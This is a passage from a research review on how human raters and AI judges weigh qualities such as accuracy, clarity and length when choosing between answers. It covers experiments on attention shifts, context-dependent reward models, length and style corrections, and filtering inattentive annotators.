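Gaze can help identify pushes. In the experiment with tilted bars, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of true difference. As with the snacks, this doesn't show that looking caused the choice.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent for AI answers. In the study, 300 people judged which of two answers was more helpful, using 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with three raters per pair. The text was blurred except where the rater placed the mouse, so the recorded mouse positions showed which words each person read and for how long.

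Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped words most often near the ends of answers, and skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. The rejected answers were slightly shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the difference. Raters reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the answer they went on to choose.

These records can show that a rater's label contains no evidence about a particular attribute. If a rater chose an answer whose only mistake is in a final paragraph they never uncovered, the choice doesn't suggest that they are indifferent to accuracy. It is harder to show that a rater is indifferent, because a rater can read a false sentence without checking it. The records also leave unclear whether raters rejected an answer because they skipped its good parts or skipped the rest because they had already rejected it.

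Raters who agreed with each other were also more likely to have reread something, while raters who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the answers. But each person judged ten different pairs, once each, so the study can't show whether anyone's attention shifted. The blurred text also made people read more slowly than usual.

Some reward models use gaze, but not in a way that could distinguish a shift in attention from a difference in preference. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced GazeReward, a reward model that takes eye-tracking features as extra input. According to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), a separate model predicts these features from the text. Two raters who judge the same pair would therefore have identical gaze features, even if one read every word and the other skimmed.

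A record of what people looked at can also miss attributes they used without looking at them. In a travel experiment in *Attention Overload* (2021), participants could open the price and travel time of each option before choosing. Some chose without opening them, because they already knew roughly how the options compared.

Researchers also try to detect ignored attributes from choices alone by looking for people whose weight on an attribute is zero. The results depend heavily on the statistical model. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) estimates that about 23% of a group of travellers ignored waiting time. It also cites research suggesting that earlier studies often found higher rates because their models couldn't represent a small but nonzero weight.

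### The same pair in a different context

If one person sees the same pair of answers in two contexts, and their choice changes more often than it does between two showings in the same context, the context is responsible. To call the change a shift in attention, a researcher must also assume that the context didn't change what the person wanted. That assumption is easy to accept if the contexts differ only in the order of two headings on a form, but much harder if one prompt is about drug doses and the other is about a toast.

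*Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) reports roughly this kind of experiment, varying the effort needed to consider the options. The data were consistent with preferences staying the same as the effort changed, but not with consideration staying the same. This is encouraging, although the experiment may have missed a change in preferences, and the options were not AI answers.

Biechy and colleagues show that an intervention has to suit the suspected bias. In their example, an observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a person with confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it, so the observer can tell them apart. But the test can't identify someone who sees every failure correctly and overlooks only some successes, because that person reacts to forced failures as an unbiased person would.

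### Questions about single attributes

Researchers can also ask raters directly. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred overall, which they preferred on each feature, such as colour or size, and which features mattered. If someone mentioned only colour, the researchers assumed that the other features were irrelevant to that choice and created new training pairs by swapping those features between the mushrooms and keeping the label.

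In simulations, a reward model trained this way needed fewer comparisons to become accurate, and a study with 36 people gave similar results. Describing the important features took no significant extra time, whereas answering a question about every feature did. But the researchers had given participants the rule for scoring mushrooms, so the study shows that people can report weights they have just learned, not that they know the weights behind their own preferences.

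For AI answers, such questions are most useful for telling whether a rater misjudged a quality or gave it little weight. If a rater picks answer B and says that B is more accurate when it isn't, the rater misjudged accuracy. If the rater agrees that A is more accurate but still picks B, accuracy had too little weight to decide the choice, whether because of preference or inattention. Asking about accuracy may draw attention to it, so the question should come after the choice. Raters' replies also need checking against other measurements, because raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues had trouble judging one quality separately from another.

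### An experiment to isolate a weight shift

A convincing experiment would have the same raters judge the same pairs of answers several times, in randomized contexts. In some pairs, one answer could be more accurate and the other clearer, by varying amounts. Experts would check accuracy, and a separate panel would score clarity. In a few control pairs, one answer would be better on both, so a shift in attention couldn't reverse the rater's choice.

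Each rater would judge every pair several times over several days, on a form that listed either accuracy or clarity first, in random order. Some repeats would use the same form, to measure how often choices change anyway. After the last session, raters would estimate the accuracy and clarity of some answers, again using both forms. The researchers would then estimate each weight separately for each form:

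log odds = (weight on accuracy × difference in accuracy) + (weight on clarity × difference in clarity) + push from screen position

Different explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Slips | Choices change as often between two showings on the same form as between forms |
| Less attention to everything | Both weights are smaller on one form, in the same proportion |
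| Attention moves between attributes | The ratio of the weights depends on the form, but the raters' estimates of accuracy and clarity don't |
| A change in perception | The raters' estimates depend on the form |
| Stable differences between people | The ratio differs between raters but not between forms |
| A change in preference | The ratio drifts over the days on both forms, and raters stand by their new choices after careful review |

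Smaller shifts take more judgments to detect. In the previous section's example, the chance of picking A was 0.38 in one context and 0.67 in the other. Researchers would need about 43 judgments of similar pairs per form to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large in one person. For a shift from 0.50 to 0.55, they would need about 1,560 per form, so they could realistically detect a small shift only as an average over many raters. PRISM has far too few conversations per person to detect either shift in an individual.

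Researchers have already done most parts of this experiment, but in different studies.

| Study | Same person judges the same items again | Attributes measured separately | Context randomized | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavares and colleagues | Yes, the same sizes of difference | Yes, set by the researchers | No | No |
| Keswani and colleagues | Yes, over several sessions | Yes, listed for each patient | No | No |
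| *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026) | Not in more than one format | Yes, listed for each journey | Yes, one format per person | No |
| de Langis and colleagues | No | No | Only the left or right position | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, by rating and ranking | By a language model | No, everyone used both formats | Yes |

The fare study is the best model for the randomized part because it randomly assigned people to see prices as absolute amounts or as differences from another price. It also checked for two problems that could affect an experiment with raters. One format might have led more price-sensitive people to decline to choose, but the study found no sign of this. About 11% of participants picked the same option in all eight tasks, perhaps without considering the attributes, but excluding them barely changed the main estimates.

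None of these studies combines all four elements for AI answers. A company that already collects labels in weekly batches and records which rater gave each one could cheaply add most of these elements by showing a small share of old pairs again with the headings in random order.

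## How can a reward model represent the shifts or correct for them?

Developers can represent a shift in attention in the reward model itself, or correct for it by trying to remove its effect from the scores or by changing the rating procedure so that it happens less.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

The most direct way to represent a shift is to score each attribute separately and let the prompt set the weights:

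score = Σ (weight of attribute k for this prompt) × (answer's score on attribute k)

Accuracy could then count for more in the question about drug doses than in the one about a birthday toast.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an early reward model of this kind. The researchers added a layer to an existing reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, to predict 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained a small gating network that takes only the prompt as input and produces a weight for each rating. As in the generalized context model, the weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

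The gating network learned its weights from ordinary choices between two answers, so it learned the mixture that best predicts what raters chose on similar prompts, whether or not they chose well.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often reward models rate the better of two answers higher. The model it started from scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. But ArmoRM also used new training data and a length penalty, and Wang and colleagues don't report results for a version with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from letting the weights vary.

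Explicit weights don't seem necessary for accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* later compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a model of the same size that gives each answer a single score. ArmoRM averaged 65.7% on seven benchmarks, and Skywork-Reward averaged 68.7%. An ordinary reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to vary the weights by prompt without listing them. Listing them does let a developer inspect and change them.

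### Weights for each community

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) estimated how the weights differ between Reddit communities. They chose 19 attributes, including verbosity, humour, empathy and respect for tradition. A large language model rewrote comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest the same, and small models learned to detect each attribute from these rewrites. They then trained a preference model to predict which of two comments received more net upvotes. This model computes a weight for each attribute from the post and the comment.

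Across 45 communities, the model was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for both the best earlier method and a version without the attributes. The gain is small, but the weights show how the influence of length varies by community. Verbosity had the most influence in r/AskHistorians, which expects thorough answers, and the least in r/NoStupidQuestions. Li and colleagues also checked the correlation between verbosity and approval directly. Longer comments did slightly better in r/AskHistorians (0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06).

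These weights describe groups with different members, so they don't show one person's weights shifting. They may also go out of date. The model, trained on comments from 2022, was only 69.3% accurate on comments from January 2023.

### Critiques that name what mattered

ArmoRM gives each quality it scores the same weight for any two answers to the same prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that the weights should also depend on the answers. For example, politeness may hardly matter until one of the answers is insulting.

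The paper's solution is a generative reward model, a language model that critiques both answers before choosing one. The critique can identify the decisive attributes for that pair, but training on the final choice alone doesn't ensure this, because a model can guess correctly between two options. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people, about 26% of its critiques still missed the main reasons people had given. The figure was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained mainly on choices.

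The researchers therefore used critiques written by people as an extra training signal. The model earned nothing for a wrong choice, one point for a right choice, and a bonus if its critique also matched the person's main arguments. A second model estimated the match for pairs that had no human critique. With the bonus, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but its seven separate scores average 63.4%.)

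AI judges also compared two language models, one trained with each version. They preferred the one trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other in 39%. The preferred model wrote shorter answers, so a bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result.

A written critique records the reasons people give for choosing an answer, which may differ from their actual reasons. A rater who was impressed by an answer's length might call it "thorough", and a model trained on that critique would learn to give the same inaccurate reason.

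### Weights that belong to a person or an occasion

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let the weights vary between people:

score for person h = Σ (h's weight on feature k) × (answer's value on feature k)

The model learns one set of features for everyone, using choices labelled with an anonymous code for each rater. To adapt it to a new person, a developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which takes about 30 choices.

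The tests of this mostly used simulated raters, who each liked or disliked 13 features such as length and the number of adverbs. After ten choices by a new rater, the model predicted that rater's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. Two large language models given the same ten choices did no better than chance. Estimating a person's weights didn't help when the features came from a reward model trained without rater codes, so a developer who might want to separate raters later should keep the codes from the start.

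The same method could give each rating session its own weights by adding a session-specific difference, as Chen and colleagues did for each conversation. In the earlier example, raters picked A with probability 0.38 in one context and 0.67 in the other. Always predicting A would be right 52% of the time, while knowing the context and predicting the more likely answer in each would be right 65% of the time.

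However, weights fitted to a session are harder to use than weights fitted to a person. Someone who returns to a chatbot probably has similar tastes to last time, but the afternoon when a rater was tired won't come back. The developer has to decide which session's weights the chatbot should try to satisfy. Dropping the session's difference and using the person's average removes shifts that cancel out over many sessions but keeps any that occur in most of them.

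Barreto and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of labels, the guarantee on how well a model generalizes is strongest when as many raters as possible give one label each. The same reasoning supports collecting a few labels from each of many sessions, but estimating a session's weights takes many labels from that session.

The method by Sun and colleagues infers a new rater's weights from a few example choices, without retraining. They tested it on data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, holding out some of the people as a new group. With 16 example choices, the model predicted the new group's choices correctly 63.1% of the time, or 70.5% if it also had their response times. In simulations, response times improved predictions for unfamiliar kinds of people but lowered accuracy on familiar kinds, from 93.6% to 87.8% for the simpler of two models.

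This approach suits sessions because a rater could make 16 choices in one afternoon. But the model would adapt to a tired rater just as it would to one with different tastes. It would predict that afternoon's labels better, but this wouldn't show whether the adapted model is desirable.

### Reward models that make little use of the prompt

A reward model can't represent weights that depend on the prompt if it mostly ignores the prompt. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a standard reward model on HH-RLHF and then deleted more and more of the conversation that came before the answers, starting from the beginning.

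| Share of the conversation deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

The result at 90% is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the deletion spares the end of the conversation, which often contains the current question. Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge an answer tends to be at the end. The result at 97% is stronger evidence, since the model still did much better than chance with almost nothing to judge the answers against.

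They also edited some conversations by hand so that a good answer no longer fitted, and the model still gave that answer a high score. These were only a few selected cases, but such edits test the problem more directly than deletion does.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, trace the problem to training pairs in which one answer would be better in almost any conversation, so a model can pick it without using the prompt. Their remedy is an added training term that rewards the model when its score for a given answer varies with the conversation.

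Dou and colleagues' own remedy, AttnRM, uses a language model to mark the relevant parts of the conversation, then trains the attention layers of the reward model's neural network to focus on them. They trained one chatbot with AttnRM and another with a standard reward model. On requests for help, the AttnRM chatbot gave the better answer in 38% of comparisons and the worse one in 22%. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 29%.

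A developer who adds "this rater was in a hurry" to a reward model's input can't assume that the model will use that information. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* tested models by adding criteria to the prompt that should have determined the choice, including one that said the rating should be random, and found considerable room for improvement.

### Removing length and style afterwards

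Correcting for a shift often means estimating the effect of an unwanted attribute and subtracting it. LMArena does this for its ranking of chatbots with an option called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds of X over Y = (strength of X − strength of Y) + Σ (effect of style k) × (difference in style k)

The ranking then uses only the strengths, which estimate how the chatbots would do if their answers matched in style. Suppose X wins 60% of its votes against Y, a lead of 0.41 in log odds, and X's longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining lead of 0.11 means X would win 53% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

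Correcting for length works if length itself sways voters. If longer answers also tend to contain more useful information, the estimated effect of length includes some of the value of that information, and the correction removes that value too.

ArmoRM applies a similar correction to individual answers. Most of its 19 ratings rose with verbosity, so any mixture of them would have favoured long answers. For each rating, Wang and colleagues used

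corrected rating = rating − λ × verbosity

and chose λ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity across a large reference dataset. The same λ applies to every prompt. Even if the correlation is zero overall, the corrected rating can still favour long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others.

A third option is to give length its own term in the reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave the model four measurements of each answer alongside its text: length, toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how close it is in meaning to the prompt. The model could also learn how these measurements interact with the text. On HH-RLHF, ten models without the measurements scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and the best model with them scored 0.84.

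A reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately also predicts their biases more accurately, so better prediction doesn't correct for those biases by itself. If the model has a separate term for answer length, a developer could set that term to zero when scoring new answers. This would probably leave some of the length bias in place, because the part of the model that reads the text can also detect how long it is.

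### Estimating who was paying attention

A developer can try to identify careless labels instead of correcting for particular attributes. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to do this for chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and click the one they prefer. These users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read carefully, and the company can't give them test questions.

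Their solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If a careful user would choose the stronger model's answer with probability p, then

chance that this user chooses it = 0.5 + a × (p − 0.5)

where a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. Someone who picks the stronger model about half the time is probably clicking at random.

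In the simplest version, there are two kinds of user, casual and attentive. The method starts with a guess at how common each kind is and how attentive each is, then repeats two steps:

1. Using the current guesses, calculate the probability that each user is attentive.
2. Using those probabilities, update the guesses to fit everyone's choices as well as possible.

When the guesses stop changing, the developer keeps only the labels of users who are probably attentive.

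Suppose each user judges a fraction a of comparisons carefully and picks at random in the rest. Careful judgments favor the stronger model 74% of the time, and 80% of users are attentive (a = 0.98) while the rest are casual (a = 0.2). A user who picks the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons then has a 97% probability of being attentive, compared with 38% for a user who picks it in 30 of 50.

Attentiveness and quality are as hard to separate here as in the previous section. A careful user with a true rate of 60% looks the same as a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and a true rate of 100%. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to establish the true rate.

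A test of the method used 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Four experiments compared training a language model on all the labels with training it only on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original model from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When the same model produced both answers, filtering made no difference, because careful and careless users look alike in that case.

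The simulated users differed only in how often they clicked at random. Real users also differ in taste, and someone who reads both answers carefully but prefers the weaker model's because it is shorter would look inattentive. Filtering could then remove a minority's preferences along with the noise.

The model also can't represent a user's attention shifting from accuracy to clarity, because lower attentiveness only pulls choices towards an even split. It assumes that each user's attentiveness stays the same from one label to the next. Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness depend on the prompt and answers, since people may skim long, detailed answers. That would let a developer drop particular labels instead of all of a user's labels.

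### Changing how people rate

Correcting ratings after they are collected requires a model of what went wrong. Changing how they are collected requires fewer assumptions, but researchers have measured its effects on ratings of AI answers less often.

A company can have raters score accuracy and clarity separately, then combine the scores with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A shift in the raters' own weights then can't change how the scores are combined. Separate scores also record how large the difference between two answers is. Wang and colleagues note that when a developer reduces scores to a choice between two answers, scores of 1 and 5 produce the same label as scores of 2 and 3.

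The separate scores may not be independent. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters' judgments of one quality affected their judgments of another. Most of ArmoRM's training ratings rose with verbosity, though some of them came from AI judges, so this result isn't only about people. Either way, a bias towards length can enter every score before anyone applies the fixed weights.

According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, fixed weights work for tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries, where a company can list criteria such as correct syntax and speed in advance. They are hard to set for open-ended conversation.

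Randomizing the order of two answers can cancel most of the effect of raters' lean towards whichever comes first. Suppose answer A is better by 0.5 in log odds, and raters favor the first answer by 1. They pick A 82% of the time if it always comes first and 38% if it always comes second. With random order, they pick it 60% of the time, close to the 62% expected without the lean.

Randomizing the order of the headings on a form works less well. If raters give accuracy a weight of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, random order gives an average weight of 0.65. That is still too low if the company wants 0.8, but the error no longer depends on which form a batch used.

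Giving raters twice as long on each pair halves the number of labels a company gets for the same money. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the attention multiplier β, so doubling the time is worth the money if it raises β by more than about 41%. A smaller increase may be enough if the extra time also weakens a bias towards the wrong answer, which more labels wouldn't remove. Experiments with deadlines show that time can change which dimensions people use to sort simple shapes, but not how much β would rise for someone comparing two long answers.

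Asking raters to give their reasons in written critiques has the clearest measured benefit, a gain of about two percentage points in the experiment described above. Critiques are expensive to collect, so the researchers trained a model to supply the missing ones.

### Length as a test

Length is a hard case for both approaches, because people have good reasons to want longer answers to some prompts. The table compares the weights on length from PRISM, which are higher for longer prompts, to two illustrative guesses at what raters would want after careful thought. Both guesses assume that raters overvalue length by 2 points on an average prompt. Short and long prompts are one standard deviation below and above the average.

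| Weight on length | Short prompt | Average prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the raters' scores | 4.18 | 5.56 | 6.94 |
| Intended, if raters overvalue length equally on every prompt | 2.18 | 3.56 | 4.94 |
| Intended, if the rise with prompt length is itself a bias | 3.56 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| After removing the average effect of length | −1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Learned by a model whose weights depend on the prompt | 4.18 | 5.56 | 6.94 |

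Removing the average effect of length overcorrects under both guesses. It even penalizes longer answers to short prompts, which careful raters would still want. The context-dependent model, by contrast, keeps all of the bias. If bias also makes the effect of length grow with prompt length, the model learns that growth too and overvalues length most on long prompts.

A rater who has just read a long prompt may have less patience for checking two answers, and may take a longer answer as a sign of effort. Reward models may add to the problem, since *LongRM* (2025) found that their performance drops significantly as the context gets longer.

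Subtracting 2 points on every prompt would be right if raters overvalue length equally on all of them, and off by up to 1.38 points if they don't. The labels provide only the first row of the table, so we can't tell from them which correction to use.

A developer could test whether raters' preference for padding depends on the prompt by padding some answers with repetition and asking raters to compare each one with the original. Padding adds nothing useful, so any preference for it is a bias. If raters favour padding equally on short and long prompts, one correction for all prompts is reasonable. If they favour it mainly on long prompts, the correction should depend on the prompt as well.

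## Do AI judges shift their weights too, and do they copy those of people?

Most datasets of human ratings have too little data from each person to show how that person weighs the qualities of an answer. An AI judge can compare thousands of pairs on dozens of qualities without getting tired, so researchers can estimate its weights much more precisely. They can also change the context and have the judge repeat the same comparisons.

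### What 21 judges agree and disagree about

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 21 language models to judge 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge gave an overall verdict on each pair. In separate prompts, it also said which of the two answers had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and humour. The researchers ran every attribute comparison twice, once with the answers in each order, which took about 183 million prompts. The separate comparisons let them distinguish how a judge perceived the answers from how much weight it gave each attribute in its verdict.

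AI judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that picked the same winner. Both figures exclude two small models that chose the second answer shown about 80% of the time. One prompt asked for the best home workout routine. Answer A recommended talking to a doctor and a trainer, and answer B listed exercises. Eight judges picked A and 11 picked B, but all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers about insight rated A more insightful.

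The 85.9% depends heavily on a filter that counts a comparison only if both judges' answers stayed the same when the order changed. When the winners differed, about 22% of comparisons passed this filter. With a single order, the figure fell to 69.5%, and on a matched set of pairs, judges agreed about attributes no more often than about winners (76.5% and 76.7%). The overall verdicts came from one order only, so the filter removed noise from the attribute judgments but not from the verdicts.

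Judges also agreed less about some of the attributes that mattered most. With all 21 included, judges who picked different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 66.0% on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate, where guessing would give 50%. So some of their disagreement about winners is probably disagreement about what is true.

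### Weights that differ between judges

To estimate a judge's weights, Cao and colleagues predicted its verdicts from its own attribute judgments:

log odds of choosing A = b + Σ w_k d_k

Here d_k is 1 if the judge found more of attribute k in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer, and b is a general lean towards A. Suppose A is more correct, B is clearer, and b is zero. A judge with weights of 1.0 on correctness and 0.4 on clarity picks A 65% of the time. A judge with the two weights swapped picks A 35% of the time, although both describe the answers the same way.

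The researchers fitted each judge's weights to separate halves of the data. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.911 to 0.986, depending on the judge. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. Estimation error can't explain this gap, because the fitted weights of simulated judges that all shared the same true weights correlated at 0.944. When the researchers replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority's, the correlation between judges was 0.575, and the model predicted their verdicts almost as well as before (82.0% correct instead of 82.2%).

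Even two models from one family can weight attributes differently. In the fit with shared attribute judgments, Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following more heavily than correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy more heavily than correctness.

Individual weights need some caution because the formula records which answer has more of an attribute but not how much more, and because many of the 87 attributes overlap, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail. Cao and colleagues also ran a more direct check that doesn't use the fitted weights. They looked for pairs of answers where two judges agreed on every attribute that both had judged consistently, and required at least 20 such attributes. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time. The figure fell to 7.5% for pairs with at least 40 such attributes, so unmeasured differences in perception may account for some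 of the disagreement.

High reliability also doesn't mean that a judge's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. A judge might give accuracy a weight of 0.8 for medical questions and 0.5 for everything else. Because both halves of the data would contain the same mixture of questions, the weights fitted to each half would match closely and wouldn't reveal the shift. Cao and colleagues say that judges may well weigh attributes differently depending on the prompt, which the single set of weights they fit can't represent.

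### The same pattern in seven people

Seven people rated 23 of the pairs, 21 of which had divided the judges. For each pair, they picked the better answer and then compared both answers on two or three attributes. On those 21 pairs, two people agreed about the better answer 57.6% of the time and about attributes 92.8% of the time.

One prompt asked the chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. Answer A explained that it had no sense of time and offered to help set an alarm, while answer B promised to send the reminder. All seven people agreed that A was more open about its limitations and B more direct, but three preferred A and four preferred B. The AI judges were also divided, splitting 10 to 11.

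This study shows that people can agree on how two answers differ and still disagree about which is better, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose pairs with easily visible differences and selected the attributes to ask about. People also gave their overall verdict first, which may have affected their later answers. On the two control pairs, where everyone agreed about the winner, agreement about attributes was lower, at 84.7%.

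Across the 23 pairs, the majority of people and the majority of judges gave the same answer on 54 of 55 attribute questions, but picked the same winner on only 13 of the 22 pairs where people had a majority. This may be only weak evidence that the two groups perceive answers alike but weigh them differently, because the judges' majority sometimes rested on a single vote, as with the reminder. Also, 23 choices per person are too few to fit even five weights, let alone 87.

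### Giving a judge new weights

If a judge's attribute judgments are good but its weights are wrong for the purpose, a developer can keep the judgments and replace the weights. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the labels of three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

A quarter or more of this gain comes from the pairs taken from RM-Bench, in which the correct answer was always plain and the wrong one elaborate, so a model could find the right answer by its style. Agreement on those pairs rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points. On JudgeBench, where many labels depend on correctness, the new weights lowered agreement by 2.35 points on average, and agreement for Kimi K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. A weighted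 sum of yes-or-no comparisons was apparently a poor substitute for that judge's own verdict.

People usually change an AI judge's weights by writing a rubric, a list of criteria in the prompt. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on four judges, using the same six attributes for both. They also measured how similar each judge's weights were to the weights that best predicted the labels, on a scale where 100 means identical proportions.

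| Judge | Agreement without a rubric | Agreement with a rubric | Agreement with new weights on the same six attributes | Similarity of weights, without and with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 59, 54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 60, 74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 51, 72 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70, 72 |

The rubric helped every judge, but it lists criteria without specifying how much each should count or what to do when they conflict. With the rubric, the smallest judge's agreement rose while its weights moved further from the target. A company that lists accuracy and clarity in its prompt can't assume the judge will weigh them as intended, even if the judge's verdicts improve.

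The last column is also evidence of a weight shift, although the researchers present it as a check on rubrics. The fitted weights changed when the same judge compared the same pairs under different instructions. For two judges, the changes of 14 and 20 points are probably too large to be noise, though the study gives no margin of error. But the researchers didn't repeat the attribute questions with the rubric in the prompt, which they suggest as a follow-up. If the rubric changed what a judge took to be accurate or clear, the fit would wrongly count this as a change of weights.

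The right weights also depend on the dataset. Choosing the more verbose answer matches the labels 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset labelled by AI models, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. These percentages are simple associations, not fitted weights, so they may reflect what the labels reward or only that the longer answers in one dataset happened to be worse. In either case, a judge that learned from Nectar to favour length would do badly on PPE Best-of-K. The more correct answer, though, won more often than not in all 17 datasets.

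### Trade-offs that change with the task

To show that a context shifts a judge's weights, a study has to keep the options the same and estimate the trade-off between them in each context. Apart from the rubric comparison, the closest example concerns choices between outcomes rather than answers. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models pairs of outcomes, such as saving 100 dogs or receiving $10,000. They presented each choice both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. From 122,500 choices per model, they estimated how much each model valued 50 outcomes in each context.

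The order of the outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates, or ratios between two outcomes' values, changed much more. For the median pair, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

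An exchange rate is like a ratio of weights, because it measures how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. In that sense the models' weights shifted, but these were weights on outcomes, not on qualities of an answer. The figure of 2.47 also overstates the typical change, because it compares the largest and smallest of five noisy estimates, which always differ. For the median pair, the rate changed by an average factor of 1.55 between two contexts.

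In a separate experiment on preferences between countries, Trhlik and colleagues checked how much of the change could be noise. Giving Llama 3.3 70B a new task changed its preferences significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness of its output, so the task matters more than incidental wording. The researchers leave open whether a new task changes the model's preferences or its inference about what the user expects. Studies of human raters face a similar problem in separating what a rater pays attention to from what the rater wants.

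### Scores that change without showing new weights

Judging items together instead of one at a time changes which attributes people can evaluate, and it also changes the scores that models give. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in separate prompts, then with their earlier ratings in the prompt, then all in one list. The researchers summarized the ratings with a curve:

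size of rating = scale × amount^ρ

When ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. In separate prompts, ρ was only about 0.16 to 0.20, so a tenfold increase in the amount raised the rating by about half. When the amounts were in one list, ρ was 0.87 to 0.98, and a tenfold increase multiplied the rating by 7 to 10. The list also changed the response format, but ρ rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 when the models still gave one rating at a time and could refer to earlier ones. Comparison therefore seems to cause at least part of the increase in ρ.

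This is a change in how the models turn one attribute into a score. Each outcome was a single gain or a single loss, so the models had no other quality to weigh against the amount, and the ratings can't show whether they would have given the amount more weight if there had been one.

In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) used a task more like the forms that raters fill in. Four models scored a description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, such as its team, finances and market. Scoring all ten criteria in one prompt, instead of each in its own prompt, moved the scores by about 3 to 6 points on average, depending on the model. The largest shift was 15 points, in GPT-4o's score for the structure of the description. Changing the order of the criteria moved scores by about 2 points in GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and about 7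 in the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each condition had 30 scores, so two samples from the same condition would also differ a little by chance.

Every score was for the same description, so the experiment can't reveal any weights. But it does show a problem for companies that combine separate scores with fixed weights, because the scores can still change with the layout of the form.

The largest effect in the study came from the role assigned to the model. Camuffo and colleagues asked it which of two business models was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, a founder or an environmental activist. Switching from founder to activist changed its probability of choosing one of the business models by 85 percentage points. Whether a business succeeds doesn't depend on who is asking, though an activist might well weigh a company's qualities differently from a founder. One pair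 of descriptions isn't enough to tell whether the model changed its weights or answered a different question.

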